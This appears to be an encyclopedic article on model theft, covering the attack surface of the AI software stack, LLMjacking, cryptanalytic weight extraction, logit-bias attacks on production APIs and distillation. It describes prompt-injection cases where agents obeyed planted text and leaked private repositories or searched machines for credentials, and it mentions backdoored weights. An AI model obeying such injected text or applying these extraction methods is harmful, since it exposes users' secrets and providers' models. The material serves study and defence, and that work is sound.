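# Model theft and the AI software stack as tool and target of attack

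## The AI software stack and what can be stolen from it

Model theft is taking or using a machine-learning model without the owner's permission. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has both can run the model. Training a leading model is expensive, and each answer costs a little more in hardware and electricity, so both the weights and access to the model are worth stealing.

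Almost everyone uses an AI model through a stack of other programs, which sit between the user and the chip that computes the answer. Some of these programs look things up or run commands for the model, while others store access keys and track costs. Thieves break into them to steal what they contain. Attackers also run the same kinds of program themselves, to find weak servers or to disguise whose account they are charging. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, described AI as both an engine of attacks and "a high-value target". Whether this combination is new, or is ordinary computer crime with new components, depends a good deal on how the components fit together.

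### One request, stop by stop

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that a customer reported on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The application on the developer's machine reaches a commercial model through the provider's API, the interface that programs use to send requests and get answers. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and they usually identify the account to bill by its API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it spend the account's money without logging in. If the key is built into the application, anyone who takes the application apart can steal it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on systems built around language models, lists this threat. It is safer to keep the key on a server that the developer's company controls.

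The application passes the request to an agent framework, software that lets a model plan, call tools and act on the results in a loop. (In many coding assistants the two are one program.) The framework sends the model the developer's words and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a file. The framework carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat dozens of times before the bug is fixed. Because the model only produces text, the framework takes all the actions, often with all the developer's permissions on the machine.

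Those rights make the framework worth attacking. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure*, a security company's review of 2025, advises defenders to watch for AI tools opening the folders where developers keep cloud credentials and remote-login keys. It also notes that several assistants store users' prompt history in ordinary local files. The framework acts on the model's output, which depends on the text the model has just read, including text written by strangers. An attacker can therefore write instructions into a bug report and wait for an agent to read them, a technique known as prompt injection. Red Canary describes such an attack on GitHub data, in which an agent copied private material into a public repository. The agent could do this because its single access token (a digital pass, unrelated to text tokens) opened both public and private repositories.

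The framework reads the bug report through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles. The host is the application the developer uses. It creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each server offers tools such as "read an issue" or "query the database". The host keeps the full conversation and enforces the user's consent, and a server is supposed to receive only the information it needs. MCP is very widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in July, though automated builds presumably account for many of those.

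This is a sensible division, but the protocol cannot enforce all of it. Many MCP servers are programs that the developer downloads and runs locally. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious one can execute any command with the client's privileges. The specification's rules about who should see the conversation cannot prevent this. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already acknowledged that the standard works through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths".

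An MCP server also usually holds an access token for the service behind it, and *Security Best Practices* forbids it to accept tokens that were not issued for it. If it passes such tokens on, a thief can use it as a relay, and the receiving service's logs may show the wrong identity. A subtler problem arises when a server identifies itself to an outside service by one fixed name for all its users. Once a user consents to the connection, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser and stops asking for consent. An attacker can then send the user a link that starts a new connection under the same name. Because of the cookie, no consent screen appears, and the attacker gains access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The MCP server can prevent it by asking for consent separately for each client program.

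Each round of the loop sends a request to a model. In many companies the request goes through an AI gateway, a proxy such as LiteLLM that holds the organisation's keys to several model providers and routes requests among them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes a way to seal such proxies, describes how they handle a request. The framework presents a credential that the gateway has issued. The gateway checks it, chooses a provider account, attaches that account's real key, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the tokens used. Developers like gateways because they can switch models, cut costs and fall back on a second provider when the first is down.

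The gateway must read the traffic to do any of this. The encrypted connection from the framework ends at the gateway, which opens a new one to the provider, so every prompt, answer and tool result exists inside the gateway as plain text. The framework cannot verify that the answer it receives is the one the provider sent. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious gateways in the wild that could alter tool calls or steal secrets.

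Even a legitimate gateway is a valuable target. Microsoft (2026), which investigated an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway, reports that such a system may hold provider keys, a master key, records of all the keys it has issued to staff and the connection string for its database. Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", the class of system whose compromise endangers everything else. Red Canary recommends LiteLLM by name as a way to centralise model access and monitor prompts. Both recommendations are sound, because central storage keeps keys off dozens of laptops but also lets an attacker who breaches the gateway steal them all.

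The gateway sends the request to a model server, software that loads the model's weights and answers requests. The server therefore has access to the weights and to every user's prompts. If the company buys access from a commercial provider, the provider runs this server and outsiders know little about it. If the company runs an openly published model itself, the server is probably something like vLLM or Ollama, and the company is responsible for securing it.

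vLLM's *Security* documentation explains that the API key protects only some of the addresses on the server. Other addresses run the same model without a key, and in some configurations an unauthenticated caller can pause the service or replace the weights. When a model is too large for one machine, vLLM spreads it over several, and the traffic between them is insecure by default because the underlying library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The server also loads the contents of its cache folders without verifying them, including file formats that can run code. These choices are deliberate, since the developers assume that operators will put the machines on an isolated network, behind a proxy that exposes only the addresses outsiders need. Connecting the server directly to the internet removes the protection this design relies on.

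The weights end up in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. The model server copies them there from disk when it starts. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so large models occupy several chips at once. The weights contain no passwords and perform no checks. In an ordinary installation, an intruder with full control of the machine does not need to read the GPUs' memory, because the weights are also in a file on disk.

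That file often comes from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish weights and datasets for others to download. A hub is not on the path of the request, but everything downstream depends on it, because anyone who loads a file relies on the person who uploaded it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a study of how web security changes with language models, points to poisoned datasets and weights with hidden backdoors. Unlike the usual contaminated download, these change how the model behaves and need not contain executable malware. Some hubs also run the models they host, and attackers have used this. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Google's finding that PROMPTSTEAL, malware used by the Russia-linked group APT28, queried open models on Hugging Face to generate the commands it used to collect a victim's files.

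### What a thief can take

People use "model theft" for at least four different losses.

| What the thief takes | What the thief holds afterwards | What the owner has lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | The model itself, to run, alter or pass on | Exclusive possession, and any control that depended on running the model as a service |
| An imitation of the model's behaviour | A different model that gives similar answers, at least on the tasks copied | Part of the lead that training bought; the weights stay secret |
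| The use of the model | Answers, for as long as the key works or the server stays open | Money or computing capacity |
| The secrets stored around the model | Keys, passwords, prompts and other data | Confidentiality, and control of whatever those keys open |

The losses differ most in whether the owner can stop them. A company that discovers a stolen API key can quickly cancel it, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, while the thief can run the copy offline, where usage limits and account bans don't apply. SecurityBrief Asia, reporting on Google's research, lists proprietary models among the things attackers have tried to steal, along with source code, prompts and API credentials. Reports of attempted model theft are much rarer than reports of stolen keys.

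Imitation is harder to classify as theft, because the technique, distillation, is legal and common. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and Google Cloud sells tools for doing it. Google's terms of service forbid distilling its Gemini models without permission. Google calls such unauthorised distillation model extraction, which means copying a model's parameters or behaviour through queries. The company says it has disrupted attempts by researchers and private firms around the world. The person copying the model may be a paying customer who has not broken into any system, and Google, which sells the access, also decides whether the copying counts as theft.

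LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model access without permission, through a stolen key or an unprotected server. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives Google's figure for fraudulent charges at the worst-hit organisations, not the typical bill. An attacker does not always need an exposed model key. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief US recounts from Google's research, the attacker used an exposed GitHub token to get into a company's cloud account, switched on the AI services there, set up software for accessing models and requested a larger allowance of graphics hardware. Attackers can also use the stolen computing to commit further crimes. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victims paid for most of that ten-day campaign.

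Secrets are the most ordinary of the four, and they can give an attacker access to the others. Microsoft's August 2026 account shows how specialised the theft of secrets has become. In RAGFlow, a program that lets models answer questions from a company's documents, an intruder altered the code behind the settings page to send out a copy of each provider key as it was entered. Replacing a stolen key would not have helped while that code was in place, because the new key would have been copied too. The LiteLLM intruder was less selective, taking the gateway's keys and then preparing the machine to mine cryptocurrency, which would have been possible on any server with a decent processor.

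A single break-in can also combine several kinds of theft. Sekoia, a security company, set up a honeypot (a decoy that records what attackers do) running Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. One intruder stole the credentials on it and then tried to misuse its AI agent.

### Three meanings of "tool and target at once"

The first half of Google's May report covers AI as a tool of attack. It describes criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and, Google believes, used a model to help develop the exploit. It also describes Android malware that sends the layout of the victim's screen to Gemini, which returns instructions on where to tap. The second half covers AI as a target and argues that the most capable models remain hard to compromise directly, so attackers target the connecting software around them. Google draws on a wide range of evidence, including incident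 response by its subsidiary Mandiant, abuse it detects in Gemini and its own research, but it also makes one of the models it calls resilient. The finding about connecting software is easier to credit because Microsoft's investigations support it.

Putting a chapter on tools next to a chapter on targets does not yet show any connection between them. There are three connections one could mean:

1. Different parties attack and misuse the same kind of component. In early 2026, for instance, some attackers experimented with the AI agent OpenClaw in their research on software flaws, while others distributed malicious add-ons for it.
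2. An attacker breaks into a component and then uses it against others. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised the LiteLLM project, among others, and the tampered software stole secrets from the organisations that built with it.
3. Someone attacks an attack tool. A company might, say, plant text on a decoy server that causes an intruder's AI agent to reveal who is operating it.

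Shared use is the weakest of these. Google's report contains a second case, in gateways. A China-linked group runs relay software to pool accounts at several model providers, while LiteLLM appears among the victims. But this pattern isn't particular to AI software, since criminals also use web servers and break into them.

A captured component matters more, because the break-in and the later attack belong to one operation. TeamPCP's program stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens, which the group made money from through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. But the same campaign also hit Trivy, a scanner for software flaws that has no particular connection with AI, and stealing credentials through a tampered package is an old method. In the s1ngularity attack, by contrast, AI did some of the work. Red Canary describes how malicious code packages directed the victims' own AI assistants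 to search their machines for cryptocurrency wallets and credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group expects intruders to go further and use a company's internal models to find and extract sensitive information at scale, but it presents this as a possibility, not something it has observed.

The evidence is thinnest for attacks on attack tools. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes criminals who had targeted an estimated 62 organisations and carelessly left their own systems open to view, but viewing an exposed server is not an attack on the agent that runs on it. The LiteLLM intruder that Microsoft reported deleted traces of rival mining programs from the machine, which shows that criminals attack each other's software, though not that they attack AI agents. Offensive agent frameworks such as ARTEX,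 which many unrelated attackers used in autumn 2026, are more promising targets because they have to read what the machines they probe send back, and the owners of those machines can choose what that is.

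## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

A customer can sometimes work out a model's parameters from its answers alone. For the simplest models, this takes school algebra and a few dozen queries. Published attacks on commercial language models recover one layer out of many, and they need an API that allows more than plain text input and output.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, one of the simplest useful models, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and converts the total z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees the probability can compute z = ln(p/(1−p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

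Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | What this equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | bias |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | first weight + bias |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | second weight + bias |

Subtracting the first row from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The small errors come from rounding the probabilities to three decimals, and an attacker can reduce them if the service returns more digits.

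Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this worked on the commercial services of the time, using models they had trained in their own accounts as targets. For two-class logistic regressions, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The number of queries depends on how many parameters the model has, not on how much data it was trained on, which is a problem for a company that hopes to recover its training costs through fees per query.

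Neural networks are harder because the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them approximately, using the same kind of optimisation that trains a network. With 11,125 queries, they copied a small network of 2,225 parameters so closely that the two agreed on 99.96% of test inputs. One defence is to return only the label ("spam" or "not spam") without the probability. This made the attacks up to 100 times slower, but the copies still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs.

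### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the accuracy and the fidelity of a copied model. An accurate copy gives the right answers, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If a spam filter mistakenly blocks every message containing the word "invoice", an accurate copy lets those messages through and a faithful copy blocks them too. Someone who wants a free product needs only accuracy. A spammer who wants to rehearse against the filter in private needs fidelity, because a trick that fools the copy is useful only if it also fools the original.

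The highest level of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. The copy's weights can still differ from the original's. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves every answer unchanged, as does reordering the neurons in a layer. No number of queries can distinguish between such versions, and they are equally useful to a thief.

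Training an imitation on the victim's outputs is the usual way to get accuracy, but it is a poor way to get fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which agreement with the victim topped out at 93.4%, even though the imitator had all of the victim's training data and training settings. Working out the weights directly can do far better, but it isn't guaranteed to work on every network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that return zero almost everywhere except on a tiny set of inputs. If each input can take 256 values, finding that set can take on the order of 256^k queries for a network only 3k neurons wide, which is over four billion queries at k = 4. Attacks that work must therefore assume that the victim isn't built like this, which is a fair assumption about networks trained for ordinary purposes.

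### Reading weights from the kinks

Direct recovery has progressed furthest with networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat facets that meet at creases. Each crease marks the inputs where some neuron switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the network like a cipher whose key is its weights, and uses the creases to find those weights.

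Suppose a network with one hidden layer contains a neuron with the same numbers as before, weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. He moves along a random straight line through the space of inputs and watches the slope of the output. Where the slope changes, a neuron has switched, and a binary search finds the exact point. Say it is (0, 0.5).
2. He measures the slope with respect to each input on both sides of the crease, by changing one input slightly and seeing how much the output moves. Suppose the slopes are 10 and 4 on one side, and 4 and 7 on the other.
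3. He subtracts. All the other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel, leaving 6 and −3. These are the neuron's two weights multiplied by whatever weight connects it to the output (here 3, which he doesn't know). Their ratio is −2, the same as 2 to −1.
4. He gets the bias from the crease itself, where the weighted sum plus the bias must be zero. With weights 2 and −1 at the point (0, 0.5), the bias has to be 0.5.

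The attacker doesn't need the overall scale of a neuron's weights, since the next layer can absorb it, but he does need their sign. The slopes alone don't show on which side of the crease the neuron is active, so weights of 2 and −1 can't be told apart from −2 and 1. In simple cases he can find the sign by pushing the neuron's value slightly up and then slightly down, because the output doesn't change in the direction where the neuron is inactive. Once he has the whole first layer, he can compute its effect, remove it and start on the second.

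Deeper layers are harder to extract. On average, half the neurons feeding a deep neuron are off at any given input, so the attacker learns nothing about their connections there and has to combine partial results from several points on the same crease. Rounding errors also grew from about one part in a million in the first layer to one in ten thousand in the second, which can be enough to ruin the third, until Carlini and colleagues added a step that refines the estimate of each layer before moving on. With about three million queries, they extracted a 100,000-parameter network trained on handwritten digits, and the extraction took under an hour. The copy's output did not differ from the original's by more than about 0.00000003 on any input.

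The attack also rested on strong assumptions: the attacker knows the architecture, can send any real numbers as input and sees the raw output, and the network calculates in 64-bit arithmetic. In the general case, it found the signs by a search whose running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced that search with a much faster method. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which reviews the field, credits the 2023 paper with extracting a network of 1.2 million parameters. Deeper networks remained a problem. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that earlier work had recovered weights, up to their signs, in at most three layers, and traced this limit to equations with too few constraints and to creases from deeper layers that had got mixed in.

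#### When the attacker sees only a label

Even if the network returns only a label such as "dog" or "cat", an attacker can find the creases by searching for inputs at which the label flips. These inputs form a boundary made of flat pieces, which bends wherever it crosses a crease. The attacker can use enough of these bends to reconstruct the crease and, from it, the neuron that produced it.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that could, at least in theory, recover a functionally equivalent network from hard labels alone. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters, and its running time grew exponentially. Within weeks, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reported a polynomial-time attack and the extraction of nearly a million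 parameters from a network trained on small colour photographs.

Two papers by one team have since qualified that result. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that some neurons are almost always on and so almost never produce a bend. A single such neuron can block the attack, and observing it switch gets exponentially harder with depth. They got round this by inferring the neuron's weights from the next layer. According to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the step that finds the signs in the million-parameter experiment relied, for trained networks, on a program that could read the victim's internal states, which a real attacker cannot do.

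Their own attack uses only labels throughout. It succeeded on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two would agree on real photographs. This is the first complete attack of its kind on trained deep networks. The experiment two years earlier reported a million parameters, and the difference in scale suggests how much it depended on access to the network's internals.

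Defenders have tried to train networks that resist parameter recovery, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats one of these defenses. Ordinary engineering choices may offer better protection for now. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks mostly assume 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and judges them inapplicable to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

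### The last layer of a language model

Nearly all the assumptions above fail for language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list the obstacles: the input is a sequence of tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts; most language models don't use ReLU; the models contain components, such as attention, that the attacks of the time couldn't handle; they are far larger; and their APIs return numbers with few digits. The researchers therefore started at the other end of the model, with the last layer, where the mathematics is much simpler.

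A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to produce the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for instance, W turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. The scores cannot all vary independently, because they are computed from the same 4,096 numbers.

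For example, a toy model might have four tokens, a width of two, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). If the hidden vector is (a, b), the logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. An outsider who collects enough answers will notice that the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and that the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Only two of the four logits are independent, so the width must be two.

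For a real model, the attacker sends n random prompts, with n somewhat larger than h, and makes the logit vectors the columns of a matrix Q. Since each column is W times a hidden vector, Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, which is the number of independent directions among its columns, can't exceed h, and it equals h if the prompts are varied enough.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds this number. It writes Q as a product U·Σ·Vᵀ, in which Σ lists how strongly Q extends in each independent direction. Every value after the first h would be zero in perfect arithmetic, but rounding makes them tiny instead, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on open models whose widths are public. They got the correct width, 8,192, for the largest version of LLaMA. For the smallest GPT-2 they got 757 instead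 of 768, and they found on closer inspection that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The decomposition also recovers the matrix W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G, since the first h columns of U·Σ equal W·G. The attacker can't find G from the logits, because multiplying W·G by G⁻¹ times the hidden vector gives the same scores as multiplying W by the hidden vector. In the toy model, he would learn how the four tokens' scores are related but not which coordinates the model uses internally.

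#### Getting the logits out of an API

All this assumes that the attacker sees the full list of logits, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned it. OpenAI's API returned only the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. But it also accepted a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. An attacker could combine the two to recover the full list.

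A token's log probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in the same answer. The attacker takes the model's most likely token as a reference and adds a large bias B to another token to lift it into the top five. Subtracting the reference's log probability from the other token's removes the shared amount, and subtracting B then gives that token's original logit relative to the reference. If B is 20 and the API reports −0.1 for the lifted token and −2.4 for the reference, the relative logit is −0.1 − (−2.4) − 20 = −17.7, so low that the attacker would almost never have seen the token without the bias.

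With five visible places, one query measures four tokens against the reference. One complete logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries, and the attack needs more than h such vectors. Finding only the width takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more than h tokens.

OpenAI gave permission in advance for the attack on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were right:

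| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers kept the two gpt-3.5 widths secret at OpenAI's request. They extracted the full matrix only for models with no estimate in the table, checked it against the real weights, and then deleted it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

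These results are for models from early 2024 or before, and even then the attacks recovered little. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the last layer holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a recovered layer. A model's width is probably more useful to a competitor, because it gives a clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing.

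#### The same leak as a tool for customers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and without OpenAI's help. They collected almost 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only push the measured number up. The guess is reasonable but not publicly confirmed, since OpenAI confirmed the other team's figure only in private. Their further inference that the model had about 7 billion active parameters is weaker still, because it rests on comparison with other models of that width.

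They differ more in how they judge the leak. Each model's logits occupy a distinct subspace, which works as a signature. A customer could use it to check which model a provider is serving, or to catch a company that sells an open model under its own name in breach of the licence. If the outputs change while the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If both change, it has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues would rather that providers left the leak in place, and argue that the benefit to customers outweighs the harm. That argument is persuasive if the leak exposes only the last layer, but it would be much weaker if someone found a way to recover deeper layers.

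### What withholding logits achieves

If a provider stops returning log probabilities but still accepts a logit bias, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token over the one it would otherwise choose. The smallest bias that works gives the difference between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues refined this by testing several tokens at once. Their best version needed 3.7 queries per logit, against 0.25 with the top five log probabilities. Hiding the log probabilities therefore makes the attack about 15 times as expensive, which would raise the estimated cost for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to something like $30,000. A rival company could easily afford this, but it would also have to send several billion queries without anyone noticing, and that difficulty may protect the model better than the price does.

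Levels of access between these two are common. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the log probability of the most likely token. With these, a caller can find any token's log probability by binary search, with each extra digit taking a few more queries.

Removing the logit bias is the stronger defence, but it takes away a feature that customers use to ban words or steer the output. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers full outputs without it, although Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, might leak the same information more slowly. Providers could offer a plain list of forbidden tokens instead, or add noise to the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent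 LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes noise modelled on watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's text. Carlini and colleagues also tried to deceive attackers by padding the last layer of a GPT-2 model with meaningless extra dimensions, so that its width of 768 looked like 1,024.

Some commercial APIs still expose logits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the scores of the top 20 tokens, and that vLLM, the model server, returns as many as the user wants. Twenty scores are of limited use to this attack because, without a bias, each prompt brings up a different set of 20 tokens, so the attacker can't line up the columns of the matrix. A vLLM server that returns every score is fully vulnerable, but most such servers run published models whose weights anyone can download. The companies at risk are those that have retrained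 a model privately and offer it to outsiders with the scores switched on.

The older logit-bias methods recover only the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers that shared amount as well, using the rounding errors that occur when the bias is added. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. Whether a given bias changes the chosen token therefore depends very slightly on how large the original logits are. Under certain assumptions about the arithmetic, an attacker who sees only which token is returned can recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries. The method worked on all 128 test inputs with a small Qwen model in each of three popular model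 servers, including vLLM. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the whole last layer of a small model from token choices alone, again up to an unknown invertible matrix.

### The layers underneath

Once the attacker has W·G, he can compute the hidden vector that entered the last layer for any prompt whose logits he can collect, though in distorted coordinates. He can remove most of the distortion because modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all the hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The unknown matrix G stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Once the attacker has found the ellipsoid, he can turn it back into a sphere, which leaves only an unknown rotation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains the attack in these terms.

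Once the attacker has recovered the last layer, he can see the output of the layers below it, but the same method can't recover those layers. It works on the last layer because that layer is a single matrix multiplication that turns a short list of numbers into a long list of scores, which confines the scores to a small subspace. The next layer down is nonlinear, so a matrix of its outputs shows no comparable drop in rank. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* still treats recovering the next layer as the hard open problem.

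Research on extracting individual building blocks moved quickly in late 2026. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part that mixes information between tokens and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* presents an attack on a modern feed-forward part on its own, which lacks the sharp kinks that the ReLU attacks rely on. In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered an entire block of just over a million parameters with fewer than half a million queries. Their method first measures the combined effect of attention, then extracts the feed-forward part, then separates the individual attention heads, and finally adjusts everything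 together. It works with errors below 1% even when the victim model calculates in 16-bit arithmetic, so low precision no longer looks like a reliable defence.

The attacker in that experiment can feed the block any vectors he likes and read the vector that comes out. A customer of a text API can choose only among the fixed vectors that stand for tokens, and many other blocks lie between his input and the output. The block in the experiment was also synthetic and did not encode word order. Zheng and colleagues describe a November paper by Lin and colleagues that handles several layers, but it relies on seeing the final internal vector for every token and used 128-bit arithmetic on small artificial models. The last-layer attack supplies part of what these methods need on the output side, at least up to a rotation, but nothing comparable exists on the input side, which is probably the larger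 obstacle.

Another line of theory tries to learn the model's behaviour from its logits instead of recovering its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea of low rank from single answers to whole continuations. The model's scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. If this table has low rank, a learner can pick a modest number of rows and columns and reconstruct the rest from them. However, some of the rank may come from extremely rare sequences, which no efficient search will find. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an algorithm that also works when the logits are only approximately right. The algorithm produces a procedure that generates text much as the original would, so the approach is mathematically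 close to training a copy on the model's outputs.

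## Training a copy on another model's outputs

In distillation, the copier sends prompts to a model he cannot inspect (the teacher), saves its answers and trains his own model (the student) to answer the same way. He doesn't use the equations or learn the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different architecture and a tenth of the parameters. But the method works through a plain text interface, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned about it in 2026.

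### From prompts to a trained student

The prompts determine what the student learns, so a copier who wants the student to program well collects programming tasks. Copiers can take prompts from public datasets or their own customers' conversations, or have a model generate them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested one method that expands three seed questions into 498 templated questions and 499 follow-ups, making 1,000 queries in all.

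Next he collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. He can run code against tests and check calculations against known solutions. For essays or advice, he might use another model to grade them. Then he trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

If the copier can see the probability that the teacher gives every possible next token, he trains the student to reproduce these probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

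KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and treat each city as one token:

| Next word | Teacher's probability p | Student's probability q | −ln q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
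| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The divergence is 0.90·ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.08·ln(0.08/0.40) + 0.02·ln(0.02/0.10) = 0.368.

With only the teacher's text, the copier trains the student to minimise the cross-entropy, which is −ln q for each word the teacher wrote, summed over the answer. If the teacher picks its words at random according to its probabilities, the average of the last column is 0.90 × 0.693 + 0.08 × 0.916 + 0.02 × 2.303 = 0.743. This is the sum of the divergence, 0.368, and the teacher's own uncertainty (its entropy), 0.375. Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the average cross-entropy also minimises the divergence. Withholding probabilities therefore only slows distillation down. The copier needs more answers because each word shows one draw from the teacher's distribution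 instead of the whole distribution.

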